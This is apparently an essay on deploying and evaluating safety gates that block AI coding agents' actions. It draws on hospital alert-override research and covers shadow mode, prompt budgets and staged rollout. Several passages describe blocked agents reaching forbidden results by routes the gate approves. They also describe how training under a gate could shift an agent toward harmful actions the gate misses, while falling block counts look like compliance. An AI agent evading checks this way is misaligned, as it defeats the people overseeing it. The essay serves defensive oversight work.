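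The second step prevents a team from blaming the agent for a task that the gate has made impossible. Davidovich and colleagues replayed each task's published solution under their strictest limits. The solution still worked for 50 tasks, and they wrote a new one for each of another 32. The agents' success rate fell only slightly on the 50 tasks, from 73.8% to 71.8%, but dropped from 70.3% to 54.5% on the 32 that needed new solutions. Replaying known solutions takes much less compute than running agents, and it showed fairly well where the limits would lower the agents' success rate.

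Before each run, they also tried to get past the limits and checked that permitted operations still worked. They removed all traces of these tests before the agent started, which is sensible for a gate too, since leftover test files could alert the agent.

Starting both sets of runs at the block removes some of the noise in Sankar and colleagues' work, where conversations could diverge before any denial. The agent will still vary from run to run, so each kind needs more than one run.

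A blocked agent may reach the forbidden result by a different route that the gate approves, so it is important to inspect the final state. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan checked files, permissions and settings directly instead of relying on the guard's verdicts. Each run can then be counted as a safe completion, an unsafe completion or a failure, whereas a single success rate would combine safe and unsafe completions.

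The shadow log shows how often a first block will occur, and the sandbox rehearsal shows what agents do after one. Suppose 80 of 1,000 logged sessions contain a wrong block. If agents in the rehearsal find a permitted route after 55% of such blocks, ask the user after 35% and fail after 10%, the team should expect agents to recover unaided in about 44 sessions, interrupt the user in 28 and fail in 8. The accuracy of this forecast depends on how closely the sandbox matches live use. Real users may answer slowly or approve anything, and a stand-in service may lack an alternative that the real one offers. Enforcing blocks in randomly chosen live sessions would test the forecast properly.

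### Agents trained under the gate

So far the agent has been a fixed model that reacts to each denial as it comes. Perdomo and colleagues similarly assume that the same gate always produces the same mix of actions. That assumption fails if a developer later trains the agent on sessions in which the gate was active. None of the experiments above included such training, so its likely effects can only be inferred.

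Training that rewards finished tasks will reinforce whatever gets past the gate and completes the work. Often that will be a safer route, as intended, but sometimes it will be a harmful action that the gate missed. Suppose 80% of an agent's harmful actions are type A, which the gate misses 5% of the time, and 20% are type B, which it misses 65% of the time. The overall false negative rate (FNR) is 17%, but about three-quarters of the harmful actions that get through are type B. If training shifted the agent's harmful attempts to that same mix, the FNR would rise to about 51% with no change to the gate.

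An agent can get around a block without intending to evade it. The number of blocks could fall as this happens, which on a dashboard would look like the agent learning to follow the rules.

The obvious response is to retrain the gate on its own enforcement logs. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles if changes in the model affect the data only mildly and the loss function is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped with a single lowest point). Without these conditions, it may never settle. A gate built on a language model isn't guaranteed to meet them, especially if the agent is changing too.

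Retraining may settle on a stable model that isn't the best one. "Performative Prediction" gives an example in which a model predicts a coin toss and the coin's bias shifts towards the prediction. Retraining stops at a model that is optimal for the data it produces, even though a different model would have a lower error on the data its own predictions would produce. A gate could similarly settle into blocking the harmful actions that agents still attempt while missing the ones they have switched to.

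Developers can reduce the risk by rewarding agents for stopping or asking when a task has no permitted solution, and by judging training runs on their final state instead of the gate's approval. The team that runs the gate should test a newly trained agent from scratch, with new harmful test cases that were not used in training, another rehearsal, and new labels for a random sample of the actions that the gate allows.

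## What alert overrides and alert fatigue teach about escalation to people

A gate can escalate a doubtful action to a person instead of deciding alone, but this only helps if the person considers the request. Hospitals have long had this problem. Their software warns clinicians about risky prescriptions and patients who may be getting worse, and clinicians override most of the warnings, often for good reasons.

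### How hospital alerts work

A medication alert, like a gate's verdict, starts with an action. When a doctor enters a prescription, software checks it against the patient's other drugs, allergies, age and kidney function. If a rule matches, the software shows a warning before the order goes through. The doctor can cancel or change the order, or override the alert and proceed, sometimes after choosing a reason from a list.

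A deterioration alert comes from a model that calculates a patient's risk score from vital signs, test results and other records. The model updates the score every few minutes or hours and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Nobody has proposed an action at that point, so staff have to work out what to do.

In *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025) distinguish interruptive alerts, which require a response, from passive alerts, which only appear on the screen. Of the 69 studies they reviewed, 58 reported that alerts improved prescribing. The share was lower among randomised trials (8 of 13) than among the other studies (50 of 56), and most of the studies failed the review's quality checks. Alerts probably help, even though clinicians override many of them.

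### How often clinicians override, and how often they are right

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of medication alerts. Average override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%. In many of the studies, pharmacists or doctors read the patients' charts and used criteria based on guidelines to judge whether each override was appropriate. They judged 29.4% to 100% of the overrides appropriate, depending on the study, and usually agreed closely with each other.

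The type of alert matters a great deal. Karen Nanji and colleagues studied 157,483 alerts on about two million outpatient prescriptions, according to the trade news site HealthExec. Doctors overrode 82,889 of the alerts, and about half of the overrides were appropriate. Poly and colleagues give the rates for each type, including these four:

| Alert type | Override rate | Share of overrides that were appropriate |
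|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77.4% | 92% |
| Kidney function | 78.0% | 12% |
| Drug interaction | 60.2% | 12% |
| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% |

Doctors overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts almost equally often, but they were nearly always right to override the allergy alerts and nearly always wrong to override the kidney alerts. A hospital that switched off its most overridden alerts would have lost valuable kidney warnings along with the unneeded allergy ones. Becker's Hospital Review reports a similar result from Nanji's study of a 793-bed hospital, where about 60% of all overrides were appropriate, but only 2.2% of overrides of kidney-related alerts were.

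Some of the more extreme figures come from unusual or small samples. The 29.4% is from *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, in which experts judged 300 overrides. Two-thirds of those overrides came from the doctors who overrode most often, so the figure may be too low for doctors in general. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, only 28 of 382 alerts (7.3%) were clinically relevant, but the researchers had picked 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode. One study in Poly and colleagues' review found that no overrides of drug-interaction alerts were appropriate, but it judged only 15.

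A small share of inappropriate overrides can cause much of the harm. In one reviewed study in intensive care, about four in five overrides were appropriate, but the inappropriate ones were six times as likely to be linked to an actual or potential injury from a drug. At those rates, the inappropriate fifth of overrides would account for about 60% of the linked actual or potential injuries.

### Overriding an alert in order to wait

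An override doesn't always mean the alert was wrong. Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, examined an alert for patients with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure. It appeared when a doctor opened the patient's chart and offered a ready-made order for a drug and a blood test. To continue, the doctor had to accept the alert, defer it to the next visit, or override it and give a reason.

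The alert fired 1,243 times in a year. Doctors overrode it 742 times (59.6%) and deferred it 182 times (14.6%). These were the reasons for the overrides:

| Reason | Overrides |
|---|---|
| Will repeat the blood pressure measurement | 283 |
| Will review the chart | 188 |
| Will discuss with the patient | 179 |
| Other | 81 |
| Will order a different dose | 11 |

The first three reasons cover 88% of the overrides, and doctors who gave them were not disagreeing with the alert. The alert appeared at the start of the visit, when the doctor might not yet have spoken to the patient, so it was sensible to measure again before prescribing.

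Many doctors seem to have followed the advice later. The study was part of a randomised trial in which the control group's alerts fired silently. Patients in the alert group were more likely to receive the recommended care (49.9%, against 34.6%), and their blood pressure fell more. The alert was improving treatment, but counting each override as a false alarm would have made it look wrong most of the time.

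Accepting an alert doesn't prove it was right, either. Doctors signed only about a third of the ready-made orders they accepted. In four cases, the doctor appears to have signed a drug order by mistake. One patient discovered this when an unfamiliar drug appeared on the visit summary.

The override rate doesn't measure a gate's false-positive rate (FPR), even if every override marks a false alarm, because it is a share of alerts, while the FPR is a share of benign actions. Suppose a gate examines 50,000 actions and escalates 1,000, and users approve 970 of those. The override rate is 97%. If all the approvals were correct and the gate missed nothing, the FPR would be 970 of 49,970 benign actions, or 1.9%. In that case the override rate would equal one minus the gate's precision, but it wouldn't if users had carelessly approved some harmful actions.

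### Acceptance falls as alerts multiply

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested two explanations for alert fatigue. One is overload, in which people get too many alerts to pick out the useful ones. The other is desensitisation, in which people gradually stop responding to an alert they have seen many times.

In one study, 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York received almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts over three and a half years. The typical clinician accepted 19.4% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

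A clinician's acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit (95% interval, 18% to 40%). It was 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. About a quarter of all reminders were repeats. The number of patients a clinician saw made no detectable difference, so the decline doesn't seem to come from being busy.

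These are observational comparisons between clinicians. Clinicians who got more reminders may have had sicker patients with more urgent problems, and the researchers could only partly adjust for that. One result also does not fit the overload explanation well, because clinicians who received more drug alerts accepted more reminders.

Ancker and colleagues found no sign of desensitisation to six newly introduced reminders. They cite an earlier study in which it did seem to occur, as responses to an alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. They also cite a review that found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share overridden. The evidence that repetition and volume reduce attention is therefore fairly good, but it doesn't establish a safe number of alerts that other organisations can copy.

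Research on patient monitoring supports the same conclusion. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviewed 48 studies that examined alerts. Of these, 30 reported mainly negative effects and 14 positive ones. Staff sometimes ignored alarms or turned them off, including alarms that could have signalled a deteriorating patient.

A lack of complaints about alerts can be misleading. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), some staff reported less fatigue from useless alerts because they had stopped relying on them. Developers who approve every permission prompt could likewise report little fatigue when their team surveys them.

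### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives. Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, developed a model to predict sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
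| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The Epic sepsis model raised an alert in 18% of stays. It caught 33% of sepsis cases (its recall), and 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis (its precision). *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) also cites these recall and precision figures. Many of the correct alerts added little because staff were already treating the patient. Only 183 of the 6,971 stays with an alert, about one in 38, involved a patient with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

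Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team measured 0.63. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis clinicians had already recognised. A gate tuned on actions users refused would have a similar weakness.

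Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits in four health systems. The new version's AUROC was much better, at 0.82 to 0.92, but at a threshold that caught 60% of cases, precision was only 13% to 26%. The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 in one system to 37 in another, so a threshold chosen at one hospital could work badly at another.

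Those precision figures count each patient once, however often the model raises an alert. Staff receive every alert, and hospitals would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports a precision of about 4% per prediction, or 24 false alerts for each true one. When Wong and colleagues simulated silencing the model for eight hours after each alert, there were far fewer alerts, but most were still false.

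### Hard stops

One response to ignored warnings is to make them impossible to ignore. Brian Strom and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial at two Philadelphia hospitals, published in 2010. Patients who take warfarin, which prevents blood clots, are more likely to bleed if they also take a common antibiotic, trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Pharmacists already phoned clinicians who prescribed the two together, but some clinicians kept doing it.

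In the trial described in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, Strom and Schinnar (2011) assigned 985 clinicians to an alert that blocked the order and called the combination "completely prohibited" except in urgent need. To override it, a clinician had to phone the pharmacy or state that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. The other 986 clinicians got the usual phone calls, while the software silently recorded when the alert would have fired.

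The alert had a large effect on prescribing. Clinicians went at least ten minutes without reordering the drug after 111 of 194 visible alerts (57%), compared with 20 of 148 silent ones (13.5%). The effect was strongest in the first three months and then steadily declined, though a difference remained at the end.

However, this measure counts it as a success when a doctor gives up on a drug the patient needed. The team therefore also checked monthly for delayed treatment and found four cases. One patient got the antibiotic three days late, and a critically ill patient never got it as a preventive treatment. Two others got their warfarin one and three days late. The hospitals' ethics board ended the trial after six months because of these cases, although Penn Medicine says none of the four patients came to harm. Before the trial, the board had been so sure the alert would work that it questioned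 whether withholding the alert from the control group was ethical.

Four patients are about 8% of the 52 whose orders triggered the alert, with a 95% Wilson interval of 3% to 18%. Nobody knows whether the alert prevented more harm than it caused. Strom and Schinnar said that researchers would have had to examine the records of the patients who received both drugs to find out. Strom told HCPLive that hard alerts "should be used extremely judiciously", and gave the example of prescribing isotretinoin, which can cause birth defects, to a pregnant woman.

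Hard stops cause less trouble when a delay does little harm. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* (Horng, Joseph and colleagues, 2019) cites a hospital that made doctors phone the laboratory before repeating any of more than 1,200 tests. Doctors overrode only 3% of those alerts, and the hospital saved about $184,000 in two years, not counting the doctors' time on the phone.

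Horng and colleagues tested a warning that didn't interrupt anyone. Their emergency department's software drew a red highlight around the checkbox of any test that someone had already ordered during the visit. In a before-and-after comparison in that one department, unintended duplicate laboratory orders fell by 49% and duplicate scans by about 40%. Duplicate drug orders, which were rare to begin with, didn't change detectably. An agent's harness could similarly show who owns a branch before the agent proposes to delete it.

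### Permission prompts for agents

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents for whole tasks. The approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands are probably safe. The two rates also aren't directly comparable, because a plan gives people more to disagree with, including matters of taste. Still, they suggest that people engage more with one question about the task than with dozens about its steps.

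Many users also turn off some or all of the prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off altogether.

In an Anthropic study, 1,053 paid testers refused 13.6% of plainly dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. The study also tracked how the testers' attention changed over a session. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, but approving it ran nothing harmful.

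Early in a session, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they refused about 5%, while the classifier's rate didn't change.

Anthropic ran this study on its own product and used the results to justify making auto mode the default. The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose from a bad command and knew less about what it might destroy than developers working on their own code, who may well be more careful. The decline might also have another explanation, because testers who approve everything quickly might be more likely to reach 50 prompts, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the position of the planted prompt. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that these problems are unlikely to explain all of it.

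Adding these testers as a second check would have helped very little. Auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those. Together they would have stopped 943, raising the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, but the result is consistent with the experiment.

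These findings suggest a possible weakness in auto mode, which returns to user prompts after three blocks in a row. If the agent is persisting with something harmful, a classifier that has just blocked it three times hands the decision to a person who may approve it by reflex. A rare prompt that lists the three denials should get more attention than a routine one, but Anthropic's study didn't test such prompts.

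### A budget of prompts per person

A team can limit alert fatigue by setting a maximum number of prompts per person per day and tuning the gate to stay within it. If a person's agents propose $N$ examined actions a day, a share $p$ of them harmful, and the gate escalates everything it flags, the number of prompts is

$$B = N\,[\,pr + (1-p)f\,],$$

where $r$ is the gate's recall and $f$ its FPR. The equation also works backwards. With 1,000 examined actions a day, one in 1,000 of them harmful, and a recall of 80%, a budget of five prompts allows an FPR of about 0.42%.

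A more sensitive gate can stop fewer harmful actions if its extra flags use up people's attention. The next table applies Anthropic's published rates for auto mode to those 1,000 actions. It assumes that every flag goes to a person and that the testers' catch rate starts the day at 17%, falls steadily to 5% at the fiftieth prompt, and stays there.

| | Full pipeline | First stage alone |
|---|---|---|
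| Gate's recall | 83% | 93% |
| FPR | 0.4% | 8.5% |
| Prompts a day | 5 | 86 |
| Person's average catch rate | about 17% | about 8.5% |
| Harmful actions stopped | about 14% | about 8% |

The catch rates come from testers within a single session, so the bottom row is only an illustration. But both results are far below the 83% of harmful actions that the full pipeline would block by itself. Asking people for a second opinion on whether a command looks dangerous makes little sense. People are more useful when they have information the gate lacks, such as whether "the old branches" included the ones on the server. The doctors in Samal and colleagues' study could get such information by measuring the patient's blood pressure again.

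The prompt budget should cover every tool a person uses, since all the prompts compete for the same person's attention. A daily average can hide overload because the actions the gate would block come in clusters. Someone who gets no prompts for four days and 25 on the fifth averages only five a day. The team can use the shadow log to count the prompts each person would have received on their busiest days, though retries may add more once the gate starts blocking.

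No study has established the right budget. A team could start with about five prompts a day, measure how well people catch planted cases, and lower the number if the catch rate drops as prompts accumulate. The team also has to decide what happens when the budget runs out. Letting the remaining actions through would give an agent a reason to ask often, so it is safer to deny them with an explanation or send them to a colleague who hasn't reached the limit.

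### Reasons, repeats and rules to retire

People who approve an escalated action should pick a reason from a short list. The reasons show the team what to fix:

| Reason for approving | Likely problem | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| "I asked for exactly this" | The gate missed or lacked the user's request | The gate's input or instructions |
| "This target is ours" | The gate doesn't know the environment | The trusted list |
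| "It can easily be undone" | The rule is too broad | The rule |
| "This isn't my decision" | The prompt went to the wrong person | The routing |

People also need a way to postpone the decision while they check something, and the log should record postponements separately from approvals. In the hypertension study, deferring was the only way to close the alert without accepting it or giving a reason. Samal and colleagues suspect some doctors deferred as a shortcut, and in about 10% of cases doctors deferred again at the next visit. Every option should therefore take about the same effort.

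Required override reasons won't all be truthful or useful. One doctor typed only "x". But the free-text comments revealed faults that the override rate alone wouldn't have shown, such as alerts for patients who didn't have kidney disease and alerts sent to doctors who weren't managing the disease. Another commenter asked the hospital to remove an alert that "stops me from starting a visit", a complaint about timing that the team could act on.

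Ancker and colleagues suggest reducing repeated alerts to limit fatigue. A gate can do this by reusing a person's earlier answer, but only for the same action on the same target in the same session. Reusing answers more broadly creates the kind of rule that many Claude Code users have written, where approving one harmless Python script lets every later script run unchecked.

Rules that keep interrupting people without catching anything should stop generating prompts. The override rate can't identify these rules, as the allergy and kidney alerts showed, so the team has to label a sample of each rule's prompts, including those that people refused. If none of 60 randomly chosen prompts from one rule involved a harmful action, the rule's precision is probably below 5%. That may justify retiring a rule about temporary files, but a rule that protects the production database could be worth keeping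 even at 2% precision. A retired rule can go back to shadow mode, where it interrupts nobody and the team can still see if it starts to flag real harm.

### Planted test cases

Harmful actions are so rare that ordinary approvals show almost nothing about whether people are paying attention. A company can solve this by using Anthropic's method to test its own staff. The harness occasionally replaces the text of a real approval prompt with a harmful command that it will never run. It records the person's answer, tells them it was a test, and then shows the original prompt.

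Some of the planted cases should be hard to spot. Anthropic used obviously dangerous commands, but a typical failure in real use is a normal-looking command run on the wrong target, such as a colleague's branch. People will probably catch fewer of these, so a test with only obvious cases would overstate how much protection the prompts provide.

A team of 25 people who each get one planted prompt every two weeks would collect about 50 results in four weeks. If people caught seven, the catch rate would be 14%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 7% to 26%. That would be too imprecise to compare individuals, but it would show that the team can't rely on its prompts to stop most harmful actions. To find out whether attention declines during the day, the team should randomize the position of each planted prompt and record how many prompts the person had already answered.

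Planted prompts count towards the budget because they take attention too. They also need a marker in the log so that nobody mistakes them for real harmful actions. People should know that tests happen, though not when. Knowing this may make them more careful, and the measured catch rate would then apply only while the tests continue.

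## Deciding what may be blocked and switching it on in stages

A gate can be worth switching on even if most of its blocks are wrong, because preventing one disaster may outweigh hundreds of needless interruptions. If the harm at stake is trivial, leaving the gate off can be better even when its blocks are fairly accurate. The team has to weigh the harm prevented against the interruptions for each type of action, then introduce blocking slowly enough to find out whether its decision was right.

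### When a block is worth its cost

For one type of action, let $\pi$ be the gate's precision, $H$ the average harm that a correct block avoids, and $C$ the average cost of a wrong block. Blocking pays when

$$\pi H > (1-\pi)C, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad \pi > \frac{C}{H+C}.$$

The fraction on the right is the break-even precision. When one action in 1,000 is harmful, a gate with 80% recall and a false-positive rate (FPR) of 0.42% has a precision of 16%. The other 84% of its blocks are wrong and cost \$20 each, so the average block costs \$16.80.

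If a correct block avoids \$5,000 of harm, the average block avoids \$800, far more than it costs. The break-even precision is 0.4%, so the gate could make about 250 wrong blocks for every correct one and still break even. If a correct block avoids only \$50, the average block avoids \$8, which is less than it costs, and the break-even precision rises to 28.6%. The team should let those actions run.

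Doctors use the same rule to decide when to act on a test. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. That doctor treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, and should do a biopsy whenever the risk is above 10%. A team can similarly ask its engineers how many wrong blocks they would accept to save one colleague's branch. Most people will find that easier to answer than how much the branch is worth.

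A block prevents less harm than the action would do if someone could restore the data from a backup, or if the agent might reach the same result by another route. The cost of a wrong block also depends on what the agent does next. In the earlier rehearsal example, suppose the 55% of wrong blocks from which the agent recovers unaided cost \$1 each, the 35% that lead to a question cost \$10 each, and the 10% that end in failure cost \$160 each. The average wrong block then costs about \$20, and failures account for four-fifths of that. Helping agents recover may therefore improve the balance between harm prevented and the cost of wrong blocks more than a small gain in precision would.

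### Block, ask or record

Instead of blocking a flagged action, the gate can ask a person or record the action and let it run. If the person catches a share $q$ of the harmful actions and approves all the benign ones, and each prompt costs $a$, asking is worth $\pi qH - a$ per flag. The next table again uses 16% precision and a cost of \$20 per wrong block, with a cost of \$2 per prompt.

| Harm avoided | Person's catch rate | Value of blocking | Value of asking | Value of recording | Best choice |
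|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| \$5,000 | 13.6% | \$783 | \$107 | \$0 | Block |
| \$300 | 90% | \$31 | \$41 | \$0 | Ask |
| \$50 | 13.6% | −\$8.80 | −\$0.91 | \$0 | Record |

The 13.6% is the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's paid testers refused. The 90% is an assumption about a question the person can easily answer, such as whether a branch is theirs, and asking is the better option only in the row that uses it.

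A single decision for the whole gate would be wrong for some types of action. Suppose the 16% comes from 500 flags, 180 for uploads and 320 for shell commands. Reviewers find that 72 of the upload flags are right (40%) but only 8 of the shell flags (2.5%). If the harm is \$300 in both cases, the break-even precision is 6.25%. The gate should block flagged uploads and let flagged shell commands run, although its overall precision would seem to justify blocking both.

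The default settings of *Parallax*, which wrongly blocked none of its test actions, divide the work similarly. They skip the text classifier for action types it tends to get wrong and send those actions to a language model that considers the context. Some rules will not be good enough for any setting, like the validators in Xu's screen that flagged working and broken builds equally often.

Vickers and colleagues also compare each test with treating everybody and treating nobody. Treating everybody corresponds to a fixed rule that denies a type of action outright. If 2% of recursive deletes would do \$5,000 of damage each, denying every recursive delete saves about \$80 per command after subtracting the cost of the wrong blocks. A gate that never made a wrong block would need a recall above 80% to do better. This may be why engineers at Nuro deny recursive deletes in their settings and leave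 less clear-cut commands to auto mode.

Some people already make this calculation informally. Vorwerck describes how Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, weighs the time saved against how catastrophic a mistake could be. When a session touches production infrastructure, Kunsman leaves auto mode and checks every tool call by hand.

### How certain the precision has to be

The cost rule depends on the precision of each flag type, which the shadow log can only estimate. If reviewers label 50 flags of one type and find 8 harmful, the estimated precision is 16%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 8.3% to 28.5%. This small sample is enough to decide both cases, because the whole interval is far above the break-even point when \$5,000 is at stake and just below it when \$50 is at stake.

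If a correct block avoids \$150, the measured precision isn't good enough, because the break-even precision of 11.8% lies inside the interval. The point estimate favours blocking, but the gate may well cost more than it saves. If reviewers label 500 flags and find 80 harmful, the interval narrows to between 13.0% and 19.5%, and its lower limit is above break-even. The team should also repeat the calculation with the lowest plausible harm and the highest plausible cost, since its guesses about money are probably less reliable than its labels.

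Vickers and colleagues point out that in classical decision theory, the best choice has the highest expected value, whether or not the difference is statistically significant. Someone going home should take a bus that averages 30 minutes over one that averages 35, however wide the error bars. This is a reasonable argument against using limits at all. But the traveller has to choose now, while the team can usually label more flags first, and Vickers and colleagues accept that intervals can help to decide whether more research is needed. If the effort of labelling more flags would outweigh the harm of a mistaken decision, the team should go with the point estimate.

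### Pass criteria

The cost rule alone would allow too much disruption. If recall is 80%, one action in 1,000 is harmful and \$5,000 is at stake in each harmful action, blocking breaks even at an FPR of about 20%. Users would turn off a gate that blocked a fifth of their agents' legitimate actions. The cost of a wrong block also rises as blocks accumulate, so the team needs a separate limit on how many sessions the gate may disrupt.

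Demanding that a gate never wrongly block an action can be just as unreasonable. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) tested guardrail scores based on what had influenced an agent's action. At thresholds where the scores flagged none of the authorised test actions, they caught only 12 of 48 unauthorised ones with one model and 18 of 48 with another.

The rule also doesn't account for misses. A gate that catches one harmful action in ten can pass if its few blocks are accurate. That catch rate is acceptable if the gate adds to the existing safeguards, but not if the team plans to remove approval prompts once the gate is on. These criteria for one action type cover both problems. The percentages are only examples.

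| Measure | Evidence | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Labelled flags from the shadow log | Lower limit above break-even |
| Sessions with a wrong block | Shadow log, resampled by session | Upper limit below 2% |
| Recall | Harmful cases the developers never used | Lower limit above 70% |
| Missing verdicts | Run status in each record | Below 0.5% |
| Blocking and rollback | Trial in a test project | Both work |

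Wu fixed the conditions for leaving shadow mode before reading the shadow data, because the people who decide whether a monitor is ready are often the ones who built it. Wu's offline results also show why known and new failures need separate criteria. The monitor detected all six known failures in its test set, which it had been built to recognise, but none of the four new ones. Reporting only the combined recall of 60% would have hidden this difference.

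### Four stages and a way back

Passing the criteria allows a type of action to move to the next stage, not straight to full blocking.

| Stage | What happens to a flagged action | Move on when | Go back when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | It runs, and only the log holds the verdict | The results meet the pass criteria | The gate slows or breaks sessions |
| Warning | It runs, and the user sees the verdict and reason | Users understand the reasons, and warnings fit the prompt budget | Users begin to ignore the warnings |
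| Random share | The gate blocks it in 10% of sessions, then 50% | Agents recover about as often as in the rehearsal | A block causes serious harm, or too many tasks fail |
| Full blocking | The gate blocks it in every session | – | The same happens, or precision falls below break-even |

Even shadow mode needs a gradual start. In July 2019, Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for other companies' websites, released a firewall rule in "simulate" mode, its version of shadow mode. The rule blocked nothing, but its search pattern exhausted the processors on Cloudflare's servers worldwide and caused a 27-minute outage (Graham-Cumming, 2019, *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019*). Cloudflare normally released software first to its own employees, then to some non-paying customers and finally to a few test sites. It exempted firewall rules from these steps so that it could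 respond quickly to attacks. After the outage, it adopted staged releases for rules too, except in emergencies.

Cloudflare had an off switch, but its staff took five minutes to use it after someone proposed it. They couldn't log in to their control panel, because it depended on the network that had failed. The planned rollback would also have been slow, because it required two complete builds of the firewall. A gate's off switch should therefore work when the gate is down, and people should be able to reach it without using an agent whose commands the gate checks.

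Most rollbacks can be less drastic. In AgentCore, a team can return one policy to LOG_ONLY without deleting it, and AWS says the change takes effect within seconds. AgentCore keeps logging that policy's decisions while the other policies continue to block. If the team had removed approval prompts for that type of action, it has to restore them at the same time.

AWS's count of changed decisions also gives a reason to promote policies one at a time, because the service compares each trial policy only with the active ones. If two trial policies would deny the same 30 requests, each shows 30 changed decisions, and you can see that one is redundant only after promoting the other.

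### What a warning stage can measure

Steele, Eisert and colleagues (2005), in *The Effect of Automated Alerts on Provider Ordering Behavior*, wrote rules for a Denver clinic to flag prescriptions that could be dangerous given a patient's laboratory results. The rules ran for 17 weeks with the alerts hidden from doctors. For the next 21 weeks, starting in 2002, doctors saw the alerts but could still continue with the order.

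| Doctor's response | Alerts hidden | Alerts shown |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the missing laboratory test | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Abandoned the order after an abnormal result | 5.6% | 10.9% |
| Ordered the test when no alert applied | 17.0% | 16.2% |

The hidden phase shows how many tests doctors would have ordered anyway. Without it, the clinic might have credited the alert with every test ordered, rather than only the increase of 19 percentage points. A team can use its shadow log the same way. If users already cancel 5% of flagged actions without seeing a verdict, only cancellations beyond that 5% are evidence that the warning had an effect.

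The last row makes the result more convincing, since doctors didn't order more tests in general. Still, Davis (2005), in *Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems*, warns that in a before-and-after study, some other change, such as a local safety campaign, can produce what looks like the effect of the alert. Davis adds that randomised trials are often too slow and expensive for small changes to hospital software. A software team has less reason to skip randomisation, because a harness can assign sessions at random with very little code.

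For an unattended agent, the warning stage achieves little because nobody is there to read the message. A warning also doesn't show what the agent will do when it can't proceed, so that has to be learned from the random stage.

### Blocking in a random share of sessions

Hospitals have randomised alerts in this way. Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues (2023), in *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*, studied 5,060 hospital patients with acute kidney injury who were taking drugs that might make it worse. When a patient qualified, the record system randomly assigned them to a visible alert or a silent one that it only logged.

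Doctors stopped at least one of the drugs within a day for 61.1% of patients in the alert group and 55.9% in the silent group. The main outcome, worsening kidney injury, dialysis or death within 14 days, occurred in 23.1% of the alert group and 25.3% of the silent group, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.09). The alert changed what doctors did without clearly helping patients overall. Similarly, a fall in flagged actions doesn't show that a gate is helping, so the team should also count the harmful actions that ran and the tasks that failed.

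The silent group also prevented a misleading before-and-after comparison. Only 16.8% of similar patients had the bad outcome before the trial, so that comparison would have suggested that the alert did great harm, when in fact patients had become sicker during the COVID-19 pandemic. An agent's work can change just as abruptly when a company starts a migration or the vendor releases a new model.

It also matters when users are assigned to a version of the alert. *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing* (Smith, Lanham and colleagues, 2024) reports a nine-month pilot of alerts about blood-thinning drugs. The software randomised each prescriber only when they first tried to sign an order that triggered an alert. Both groups saw an alert, but one version also offered to refer the case to a pharmacist. The pilot enrolled 134 prescribers, too few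 to show which version worked better.

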